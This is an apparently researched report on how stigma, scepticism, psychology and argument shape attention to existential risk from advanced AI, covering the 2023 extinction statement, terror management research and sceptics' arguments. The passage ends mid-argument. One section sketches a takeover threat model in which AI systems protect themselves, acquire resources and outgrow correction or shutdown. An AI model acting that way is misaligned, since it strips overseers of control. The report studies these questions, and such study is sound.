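# Stigma and scepticism about advanced AI risk: their effects on public opinion, policy and funding

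## What stigma and scepticism about AI risk are, and how each could hold work back

Some computer scientists, company heads and politicians warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, possibly one that ends the human species. Many people doubt them, and some laugh at them. Scepticism is doubt, with or without good reasons, that advanced AI poses this risk. Stigma is a social penalty on a view or the people who hold it, such as ridicule, lost credibility or exclusion, whatever the view's merits. Either can result in few people studying the subject and few officials raising it, so the cause of the neglect can't be identified from the neglect alone.

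### The vocabulary of the debate

AI safety is research and practice that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their developers did not intend. The field is much wider than the debate about extinction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, covers loss-of-control risk as one of five topics in its chapter on risk assessment, and has another chapter on how to specify, build and verify trustworthy systems. AI governance consists of the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI.

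An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In their survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks.

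Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of tasks) into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and counts loss of control as a malfunction. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people who use the phrase usually have in mind a takeover by capable systems whose goals differ from human ones.

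In practice, however, people use "loss of control" more loosely. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, collected definitions from laws and research papers and found no common one. Some researchers tie loss of control to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Definitions also differ on whether there can still be a clear path back to control. Stix and colleagues therefore propose a scale with three degrees. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm and are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people could still contain at a cost, and "strict" loss of control covers permanent outcomes such as extinction. Two officials who disagree about whether loss of control is a serious worry may be thinking of different events. Stix and colleagues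 also fear that loose usage will lead to false alarms and that these will feed scepticism, which can therefore begin without any ridicule.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

Much of the debate refers back to the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

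They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. The chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, as did professors at Chinese universities, Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety said that it had confirmed signatures by email or personal contact and that no leaders from Meta had signed.

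CAIS explained in a preamble why it kept the text so short. It wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to overcome this obstacle and create common knowledge of how many experts shared the worry. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers said they hoped to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of views that people can voice in public life without seeming extreme. This amounts to a theory of stigma in which worried people stay silent because they think they are alone, and a list of eminent names shows them that they are not. But CAIS did not say in the preamble what made the concerns difficult to voice. The list could also persuade people who simply doubted the risk, since the opinion of leading scientists is some evidence about a scientific question. Growth in public discussion after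 May 2023 would therefore not show by itself whether the statement had reduced stigma or scepticism.

### Stigma, scepticism and their rivals

The modern study of stigma starts with the sociologist Erving Goffman's *Stigma* (1963), which defines it as "an attribute that is deeply discrediting". Most of his cases concern disability, illness or a criminal record, but he also lists "radical political behavior" among the signs from which others infer a flawed character. Pachankis and Wang likewise count non-mainstream political beliefs among stigmas, so the concept extends fairly easily to opinions.

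Goffman distinguished "discredited" people, who assume that others already know about their mark, from "discreditable" people, who assume that others don't know and can try to keep it that way. A belief about AI is invisible until its holder voices it, so most people who hold a stigmatised belief can escape the penalty by saying nothing. An observer who looks for incidents of ridicule may therefore find few even where the fear of ridicule is strong. Goffman also described "courtesy stigma", which this report calls stigma by association, in which discredit passes from a group to a person or idea linked with it. He thought it weakens as it spreads and gives people a reason to avoid the connection or break it off.

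Link and Phelan (2001), in *Conceptualizing Stigma*, define stigma more narrowly, as something that exists only when several things happen together: people label a difference, link the label to a negative stereotype, and separate "us" from "them", and the labelled people lose status and suffer discrimination. They add that all of this requires power. Psychiatric patients may call certain clinicians "pill pushers", joke about them and avoid them, but the clinicians do not become a stigmatised group, because the patients lack the power to make them lose status or suffer discrimination.

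By this standard, the word "doomer", a mostly pejorative label for someone who expects or warns of catastrophe from AI, is only a possible case of stigma. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, observed that online debate had begun to turn tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" as the rival insults. Whether either insult carries a penalty depends on who uses it against whom. The head of a large AI company probably loses little by signing a warning, but a doctoral student with a sceptical supervisor might lose more. In an office where most people are worried about AI, the sceptic could be the one penalised.

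Link and Phelan prefer the word "label" to "attribute" because "label" leaves open whether the description is true. Likewise, we can't judge whether a view about AI risk is true from evidence that people mock it, or conclude that its critics act from prejudice because there is a good argument for it.

Suppose two legislators decline to sponsor a bill on loss of control over AI. The first has considered the arguments and thinks the risk is negligible, a position with serious reasons behind it. The second thinks the risk is real but expects ridicule from colleagues and the press. Their public records are identical, but only the second is responding to stigma. New evidence about AI systems might change the first legislator's mind, whereas the second already accepts the evidence and is waiting for others to speak up, perhaps starting with a respected colleague.

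Stigma and scepticism are harder to separate in practice. Someone who has heard a claim mocked for years may come to think it false without ever examining it. A survey would correctly record that person as a sceptic, even though stigma produced the scepticism.

Besides stigma and doubt, low salience and opposing interests could explain why legislators don't act on AI risk. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important, which differs from whether they express concern when asked. Kestin and Soares cite a YouGov poll of July 2023 in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the CAIS sentence, but that figure measures concern when asked. The same voters may choose candidates based on rents and hospitals, and if so, a legislator who ignores AI is judging their priorities correctly. A legislator may also believe the warning but protect an AI company that employs people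 in the district. Some critics object on grounds of priority, because they hold the distraction hypothesis, which is the claim that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to its present harms. A person can hold this hypothesis and still think the existential risk is real.

Framing, the choice of which aspect of an issue to emphasise, is relevant to all of these. The CAIS signatories listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but an advocate of much the same law could talk about jobs or children instead. If the message about jobs wins more support, the extinction message may have carried a stigma. It is equally possible that listeners think job losses are more likely than extinction, or more relevant to their own lives.

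### Four routes from attitude to outcome

An attitude holds work back only if it changes what people do. Researchers might stay out of the field, or work in it but keep quiet about their worst fears. Link and Phelan describe this mechanism for mental illness, where people who expect rejection act defensively or avoid contact even if nobody has yet rejected them. Similarly, a student who expects ridicule may choose another topic before anyone ridicules them. Stigma would be a plausible explanation if researchers expressed more worry anonymously than comparable researchers did under their own names, and gave reasons that concerned reputation. If the anonymous answers are just as doubtful, doubt about the risk is the likelier explanation. If worried researchers go elsewhere for better pay or for a problem they think they can solve, stigma is not the cause.

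Existing testimony on self-censorship is limited. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a classification of speakers' arguments about AI risk, attributes to six speakers the view that complacency and denial delay AI safety. On this view, researchers and institutions fall into motivated thinking, self-censorship or denial because the risks are unsettling. These speakers are on the pessimistic side of the debate, and their number does not measure how much self-censorship occurs. The motive they describe is dread of the danger itself rather than fear of looking foolish.

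Stigma can reduce funding even when no one shows open contempt. Link and Phelan give the hypothetical example of schizophrenia research getting less money because the illness is stigmatised. Patients would then suffer even if everyone they met treated them kindly. AI safety could lose funding in a similar way, but a small budget doesn't prove it, since funders may think the danger is remote, think the projects are weak, or stand to lose from the results. A better test would be to send reviewers the same proposal, randomly showing or hiding the applicants' link to a group known for extinction warnings. If showing the link lowers the score but doesn't change reviewers' estimates of the danger or the project's chances of success, stigma by association is a strong candidate explanation. If reviewers also lower their estimate of the project's chances, they may sincerely see the link as evidence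 of the applicants' poor judgement.

Officials can have good reasons, unrelated to stigma, for not addressing advanced AI risk. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that regulators and safety institutes must divide limited resources among many risks. South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. An official who waits may therefore be cautious rather than embarrassed. It would be evidence of stigma if officials called the risk serious in confidence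 but avoided it in public, and explained the difference by what colleagues or journalists would think of them. Another sign would be if officials spoke more openly after learning that respected colleagues share the worry, but not after news about voters' concern or about the technology. An official who acts only when voters start to care is responding to the issue's salience rather than to stigma.

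Finally, public silence could hold work back by reducing the pressure on everyone else to act. If stigma causes that silence, some people should be worried, underestimate how many others are worried too, and become more willing to speak up or sign a petition once they learn the true number. If the cause is low salience, people would talk about AI risk without embarrassment, but the subject would seldom come up. Sceptics would say that they disagree, whether anonymously or in company. People whose income depends on AI might oppose restrictions whatever they thought of the danger.

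### What surveys, experiments and case reports can establish

A case report, such as a scientist's account of being laughed at by colleagues, can show that something happened at least once, and sometimes how, but not how common it is. People with a grievance are more likely to tell their story, and those who avoided ridicule by keeping quiet have no story to tell. People may also struggle to name any single event that harmed them because, as Link and Phelan explain, those with low outside status lose influence in small groups through interruptions, nods and who gets to speak.

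Surveys can estimate how many people hold a view at a given time, provided the sample resembles the population and the wording is fair, but they are less good at showing why people hold it. Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people with a background in machine learning and got 111 responses. The respondents least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals like self-preservation. They may doubt the danger because they don't know the arguments, or they may see no reason to read about a danger they already doubt. They may also avoid the literature because it has a poor reputation, which would be stigma. The sample may have contributed to the pattern too, since most of its safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

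Asking the same people twice helps only somewhat. At a Harvard book talk in March 2026, Kestin and Soares matched the answers 89 attendees gave before and after the talk, and the mean estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. There was no comparison group. The arguments may have persuaded people, but Kestin and Soares concede that some may have felt social pressure to report a higher number afterwards.

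Randomised experiments deal with this problem by letting chance decide what each participant sees. Link and Phelan recount one from 1987 that could serve as a model for work on AI. The researchers wrote a short description of a person, whom they randomly labelled either a former mental patient or a former back-pain patient. Readers who believed that mental patients are dangerous rejected the person labelled a former mental patient, but that belief did not affect reactions to the person labelled a former back-pain patient. Because the label was assigned at random, the person's conduct could not explain the difference. An equivalent study would give all readers the same warning about AI but call the speaker a doomer in half the copies. If the labelled speaker lost credibility, the label would be the cause, at least among those readers. The study would not show how often working researchers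 and officials encounter the label, or whether any grant or bill has failed because of it.

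## Psychological and social explanations of why warnings are dismissed

Most of the psychology that writers use to explain the dismissal of AI warnings comes from experiments on other subjects, such as patriotic essays and lists of adjectives. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI most fully in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a preprint on how campaigners could mobilise the public. They begin by asking why, three years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, there was no mass movement and very few people searched the web for "AI extinction", even though eminent people had been warning of extinction since the release and the press had covered their warnings widely.

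Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people dismiss warnings about AI because they avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers that have no link to their own lives. They also suspect that films have made an AI takeover seem like fantasy. They conclude that extinction messages will not build a movement, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. None of the three main mechanisms involves stigma, because they make people doubtful or inattentive without leading them to penalise anyone.

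There may be less dismissal to explain than Trippenbach and colleagues suppose. They cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about loss of control, a share that has held steady. If most people are already concerned, low salience could explain why they don't act. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Search data are also weak evidence of dismissal, since a worried person has no particular reason to search for "AI extinction".

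### Reminders of death

Terror management theory, which the psychologist Jeff Greenberg and colleagues set out in the 1980s, holds that people keep away the thought of their own death by clinging to their self-esteem and their culture's worldview. It predicts that a reminder of death ("mortality salience") makes people defend that worldview more strongly. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that people will minimise, avoid or reject a message about extinction. Their example is "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", which is also the title of a book about superintelligence.

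*Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, describes a typical experiment that Greenberg and colleagues published in 1994. Some American participants reflected on their own death, while a control group did not. All of them then evaluated two essay writers, one for the United States and one against it. Those who had thought about death preferred the pro-American writer more strongly than the control group did.

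Nobody in this experiment received a warning, so it did not test whether people dismiss them. Applying the result to AI also assumes that confidence in humanity's future is part of the worldview people defend. Someone who already distrusts technology companies, or who believes for religious reasons that the world will end, might instead hold that view more firmly after a reminder of death and so welcome a warning about AI.

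It is also doubtful that the original effect is robust. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein and colleagues had 21 American laboratories repeat the 1994 experiment with more than 2,200 participants. Half of the laboratories, chosen at random, designed their own version from the published description, and the others followed a procedure based partly on advice from several of the original authors. Neither group found the effect. Klein and colleagues don't conclude that it is unreal. They collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, and at least one of the original authors had said that they would not run the study then. But *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the data under many different assumptions, and most of the analyses counted against the effect. In *Not so terrifying after all?*, Treger,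 Benau and Timko (2023) also failed to replicate it in their own studies, although they could not rule out that online recruitment was to blame.

The fairest summary of the whole literature is probably *Managing the terror of publication bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025), which examined between 643 and 825 studies using several methods that correct for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The methods often disagreed. Chen and colleagues concluded that some of the studies reflect real effects, but that these vary greatly, most studies were too small, and many individual findings may be spurious. They advise anyone planning a replication to expect a correlation of 0.18, which would mean that the reminder of death accounts for about 3% of the variation in people's responses. A critic at the blog Replication Index was harsher, writing in *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) that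 the review might be "the nail in the coffin" for the theory.

In a *Registered Replication Report*, 22 laboratories in 11 countries tested 3,447 people and confirmed the narrower claim that experimenters can bring thoughts of death to mind. The effect was strongest when measured immediately. A blunt sentence about extinction can therefore probably make people think of death, but no experiment appears to have tested whether thinking of death leads them to reject a warning about AI.

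Some indirect evidence suggests that reminders of death don't make people defensive about AI risk. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about the book whose title Trippenbach and colleagues expect to trigger denial. Among attendees who had known little about the subject, 60% gave a higher estimate of the risk afterwards and none gave a lower one. The only group whose estimates fell was the self-described experts, of whom 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it. These people chose to attend, so a general audience might react differently. But if reminders of death made newcomers defensive, we would expect at least a few of them to have lowered their estimates. In experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, people who read apocalyptic warnings also stayed alert to AI's present harms, so they had not shut out the subject as a whole.

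Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion and policy even though its subject was mass death. They reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. This may explain why nuclear war felt closer than an AI takeover does, but it doesn't support the argument about death, because a film about nuclear war must remind people of death at least as strongly as a sentence about AI does.

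They also have to explain why AI safety researchers responded to extinction warnings when most people supposedly can't. They suggest that these researchers are unusually able to think about death and still function, but leave the question to future research. Without an independent measure of that ability, the theory is hard to refute, because anyone persuaded by a warning can be counted as an exception.

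### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each period. If it doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is 2^(*t*/*d*) times its original size. Suppose a measure of AI ability starts at 1 and doubles every six months, so that it reaches 4 after one year, a gain of 3. Someone who expects the same gain every year will predict 16 after five years, but the measure will have doubled ten times and reached 1,024. The straight-line forecast is then too low by a factor of 64, even though it was correct after one year.

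People tend to underestimate fast growth. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 1975 study by Wagenaar and Sagaria, which asked people to continue a fast-growing series by intuition and found that their estimates were far too low. They also cite research from 2021 in which this bias affected highly educated people, even those who knew about it. They think the bias makes the public underrate recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. A scenario such as *AI 2027*, in which progress speeds up sharply within a few years, then feels unrealistic and is easy to dismiss.

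Some public comments fit this account. The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans who disagreed with the 2023 extinction statement why they did, and reported the answers in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. About 22% said that AI was not a threat yet. One recalled writing a paper in 1984 on how AI would destroy humanity, and another said they could not get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably. Rethink Priorities was struck by how many respondents treated AI's present limits as reason enough not to worry now.

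But the same comments fit other explanations. The respondents may have expected progress to stall, or thought that people would have time to respond if it didn't. Neither belief is an arithmetic error, since growth can be exponential for years and then level off. The bias also concerns how fast AI will improve, whereas many sceptics doubt that a highly capable system would be dangerous at all. Researchers could test the explanation by asking people to extend a record of AI progress, correcting the arithmetic for a random half of them, and seeing whether that half then worried more. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research on the bias, but none of it is about AI.

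### Dangers without precedent or personal reference

The "self-reference effect" is a finding about memory. In a 1977 experiment by Rogers and colleagues, people answered different kinds of questions about a list of adjectives, and were more likely to recall a word later if they had been asked whether it described them. Trippenbach and colleagues extend this finding, claiming that people struggle to engage with dangers they can't relate to their own experience. They think accepting the risk of an AI takeover feels like a leap of faith because nobody has lived through one. The extension is plausible, but a person can remember a warning and disbelieve it, or forget the details and stay worried.

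The "availability heuristic", which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1973, is more relevant to belief. According to them, people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of examples, and there are no real examples of human extinction. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by the campaign group PauseAI, makes a similar point, observing that many people have predicted the end of the world and all of them have been wrong so far. Although it is often sensible to discount a prediction because similar ones have failed, this track record is less informative than it looks, because nobody would be around to count a correct prediction.

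Trippenbach and colleagues find support in the rise in searches for "AI regulation", previously close to zero, in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. They explain the rise by saying that any parent can imagine losing a child. That may well be right, but the reports also described events that had already happened, and one led to a lawsuit. The public may have responded to the stronger evidence, or to a problem that a law could plausibly fix.

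Studies of AI itself give this explanation only limited support. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed American voters and AI experts on the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios. Both groups rated existential outcomes, such as the collapse of civilisation, as much less likely than economic or ethical harms but considerably worse. People who rate an outcome as exceptionally bad have understood what it would mean, so their doubt seems to be about its probability. A lack of precedent could explain that doubt, but so could a considered judgement that the outcome is improbable. The voters also gave AI's large-scale risks higher probabilities than the experts did, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that ordinary psychology stops the public from accepting risks that experts recognise.

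The 2025 study *First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use Is Linked to Greater Perception of AI Threat* bears on whether the reference has to be personal, since, as its title says, using "we" rather than "I" is linked to a stronger sense of threat. If people responded mainly to what affected them individually, we might expect "I" to have the stronger link. But perceiving a threat is different from signing a petition or calling a legislator, which is the outcome that interests Trippenbach and colleagues.

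AI researchers may find the danger hard to accept because it would come from their own work, rather than because it seems remote. PauseAI quotes an interview in which Yoshua Bengio tried to explain why he had taken so long to accept the warnings. He said it was very hard for the ego to accept that decades of one's own work might be very dangerous to humanity, and added, "I think that I didn't want to think too much about it". This is one scientist's account, given after he had changed his mind.

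### Resemblance to film plots

Films could undermine a warning by making the danger seem made up, or by making the person who describes it look silly, which is closer to stigma. Trippenbach and colleagues worry about the first effect. They accept that *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* help people picture a loss of control, but fear that the heroes and killer robots lead audiences to put AI takeover in the same category as superhero villains. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, described something closer to the second effect in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*. When the institute began to talk about AI risk, she said, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it".

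Few sceptics give films as their reason. Among the people who told Rethink Priorities why they disagreed with the extinction statement, 2.9% (about ten people) mentioned science fiction. About 36% said that other problems mattered more, and 23% said that AI would not cause extinction. The survey is not conclusive, because people may not notice what has influenced them, and few would admit that a film had shaped their view of a scientific question. Still, if the association with films were the main obstacle, we would expect more people to mention it.

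Films could also make people more worried. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that both experts and ordinary citizens turn to fiction when history offers few examples of the event they are trying to judge. People who have seen *The Terminator* can easily imagine machines turning on humans, so the availability heuristic would lead them to think it more likely.

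The closest test concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Opponents call them "killer robots" to attract attention, according to the political science site Good Authority. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found in a survey that support for a campaign to ban them was the same whether the question used that phrase or a neutral description, though she thought the label did affect media coverage. The association with films therefore seems not to have reduced public support for the campaign, but people may find a weapon easier to take seriously than an AI system that escapes human control.

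### Association, silence and distrust

People also judge a warning by who else believes it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research from the 1940s in which voters took their cues mainly from trusted people in their own communities, and suspect that logical arguments about extinction failed partly for this reason. People who rely on such cues can reject the warning even if they don't fear death or misjudge growth.

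Stigma by association could be one reason people dismiss warnings about advanced AI. According to PauseAI, critics have called people who work on AI safety racists and cultists, and these accusations make others reluctant to voice their concerns. PauseAI concedes that the comparison with a cult can seem to fit, because people in the field are often passionate and use a lot of jargon. It gives examples but no measurements. As a campaign group, it also has an interest in this explanation, because blaming prejudice and denial lets it avoid asking whether its arguments are convincing.

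Silence could spread even without such insults. Students who don't follow a lecture may all keep quiet because each takes the others' silence as a sign that they understood. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others don't. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement seem to have had something like it in mind when they wrote of creating common knowledge about how many experts were worried. PauseAI quotes the computer scientist Jeff Clune, who said that it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". Clune was describing fear of a penalty, and his remark doesn't show that his colleagues were privately worried too, as pluralistic ignorance would require.

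Researchers know fairly well how many Americans are worried about AI, but not how common Americans think that worry is. In an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, 59% agreed with the extinction statement and 26% disagreed. If the same people had guessed that only a third of Americans agreed, pluralistic ignorance would be a strong candidate explanation for public silence, whereas a guess of 60% would rule it out. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have collected such guesses about AI risk from the public, researchers or officials. This is a serious gap because an organisation could correct an underestimate simply by publishing the true number.

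Distrust of the messenger can be a perfectly reasonable ground for dismissing a warning, since we usually discount a claim when the speaker gains from our believing it. Some critics say that AI companies talk about extinction to advertise the power of their products, and a listener who accepts this will give little weight to a chief executive's warning. Another listener may give the warning extra weight, reasoning that a company is unlikely to call its own product deadly unless it believes this. An executive's signature on the 2023 statement could therefore make it more convincing to some readers and less convincing to others.

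Many people distrust AI companies. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 42% thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. This distrust may lead people to dismiss the companies' warnings, but it may also lead them to doubt the companies' reassurances and worry more. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) examines how Americans' trust in companies, government and AI systems relates to their sense of risk and their support for regulation. Such correlations can show whether distrustful people are more worried in general, but only an experiment that randomly varied the speaker could show whether distrust weakens a warning.

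### How the asteroid "giggle factor" faded

Scientists who warned about asteroids also met with laughter, which they called the "giggle factor". Don Yeomans, who headed NASA's programme on near-Earth objects, recalled that the field had hardly existed twenty years earlier, and that people would laugh and ask when an asteroid had last hit, in a passage that The Dish reprinted in *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013). The last seriously damaging impact had been in 1908, over a remote part of Russia. His colleague Lindley Johnson told The Planetary Report, "We got laughed at a lot". Films may also have contributed. *Are We Doing Enough to Protect Earth from Asteroids?*, in Scientific American, observed that an asteroid apocalypse seemed to belong in the cinema rather than in serious science.

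Attitudes began to change after astronomers discovered the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 in 1993. Between 16 and 22 July 1994, its fragments crashed into Jupiter and left huge dark scars in the planet's atmosphere. NASA, in *How Historic Jupiter Comet Impact Led to Planetary Defense*, calls this a wake-up call and says the same comet could have caused a global disaster on Earth. Officials began paying more attention, and according to the Planetary Society's *What the Shoemaker-Levy 9 Impact Taught Us*, NASA recommitted to finding dangerous objects. A much smaller object later exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, causing the first known injuries from such an event, according to Astronomy's *Why the asteroid threat should be taken seriously*. By then NASA already had a programme searching for such objects.

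The case suggests that ridicule can fade within a couple of decades, and that a visible event can help more than further argument. But the evidence comes largely from the recollections of people who ran the programmes, and nobody seems to have measured the giggle factor before and after 1994. We also can't tell how much of it was stigma, because the impacts on Jupiter gave doubters new evidence and made the subject respectable at the same time. Yeomans said that people had not taken the threat seriously "simply because we didn't see them", which describes honest doubt at least as well as fear of embarrassment.

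The danger from AI is also harder to demonstrate than the danger from asteroids and comets. After seeing the scars a comet left on Jupiter, few scientists disputed that a large one could devastate the Earth, and astronomers can count the objects that cross our orbit and calculate their paths. Nobody can calculate what a future AI system will do in the same way, or watch one escape human control from a safe distance. Smaller failures might persuade some doubters, but others could reasonably reply that a system people managed to stop is poor evidence that they would be unable to stop another.

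## The arguments for doubting that AI threatens humanity

People who dismiss warnings about AI mostly give their reasons in newspapers, magazines and blogs, and few academic papers have examined them. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restated three common arguments from this popular debate as premises and conclusions. They aimed for plausible reconstructions and don't claim that any particular critic would endorse every line. They conclude that none of the three justifies neglecting the risk. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and this is a reason to check whether the paper treats the sceptics fairly.

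The argument that AI threatens humanity has several steps. People can't state exactly what they want an AI system to do, so it may end up with goals that conflict with theirs. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. If it can also improve itself, it may far exceed human ability, and by then nobody could correct it or switch it off. A sceptic has to reject only one of these steps to doubt the conclusion. Some critics reject none of them and object only to how much attention the subject gets.

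People can also believe AI is highly capable and still doubt that it is dangerous. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, thinks we may already have something like artificial general intelligence, AI that performs well across a wide range of tasks. Yet in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* (2026), he told Yascha Mounk that extinction by AI is "a made-up risk", on a par with aliens landing tomorrow. He blames science fiction for the worry, but an idea that began in fiction can still be true, so his low estimate needs other support.

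### Distraction from present harms

Critics often use the distraction hypothesis as a reason not to discuss extinction at all. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru regards such talk as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch would rather concentrate on misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument like this:

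1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. It therefore distracts from the harm AI does today.

The argument's conclusion follows from its premises, but Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for those premises. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the worry. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right.

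These examples show that politicians still act on present harms, but they can't show how much more politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. James O'Sullivan's Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* gives examples that leave a different impression: American obligations on developers of very large models, a British taskforce on extreme risks, and a section of the European Union's AI Act about future systems. O'Sullivan concludes that political effort is going to speculative technology.

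Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* against making AI extinction risk a global priority. They are three academics at universities in Montreal and a vice president at Google. They accept that most researchers who raise the alarm are sincere, and they want some research on extinction to continue. But they argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, and that a rule designed for one danger can make another worse. For example, restricting the release of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, makes sense if the fear is an AI system beyond human control, but it could also reduce transparency and protect monopolies.

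This conflict between remedies is harder to answer than the general complaint about attention. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that a reader can worry about both kinds of harm, but a parliament still has to choose which version of a law to pass. Swoboda and colleagues concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data might help with present harms but do little about extinction.

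The distraction argument, even if sound, does not establish how large the existential risk is. If the chance of extinction were 10%, giving somewhat less attention to biased software would be justified. Critics who want to lower the priority of preventing extinction therefore also need to show that extinction is unlikely.

Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. To calculate expected harm, we multiply how bad an outcome is by its probability. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero gives an infinite result, and the risk outranks every other problem however unlikely it is. They are right to find this unconvincing, but the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on treating extinction as infinitely bad. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion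 people comes to 80 million expected deaths, which would justify ranking AI alongside pandemics. Richards and colleagues would presumably reply that the probability is far below 1%, and their grounds for saying so are mostly physical.

### Physical limits and checkpoints

Species have driven others extinct by competing for resources, hunting or consuming them, or changing their environment. Richards and colleagues argue that AI can do none of these on its own. People supply its energy, chips and networks, it can't physically hunt anyone, and it can't build data centres without people. A superintelligence would presumably see that it depended on us and try to keep us alive, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that produce our oxygen. The danger would become realistic only if machines ran the entire economy, from mines to chip factories, and robotics is advancing much more slowly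 than software.

They also deny that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants probably changed the atmosphere enough to help kill three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. This undermines the crude analogy that AI will treat us as we have treated other animals, but it is not very reassuring, because it also means that a mass extinction can happen without intelligence or hostility.

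The argument from dependence is about timing, because an AI system that needed people would have a reason to keep them alive only until it could replace them. Richards and colleagues accept this, but say that full automation would take a long time and give people many chances to intervene. Others have made the point more bluntly. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice computers exterminating them and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though chiefly because people might misuse it.

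Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the checkpoints argument as follows:

1. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, events would have to pass several checkpoints. For example, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, or fail to shut it down in time.
2. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
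3. People can therefore prevent the catastrophe.

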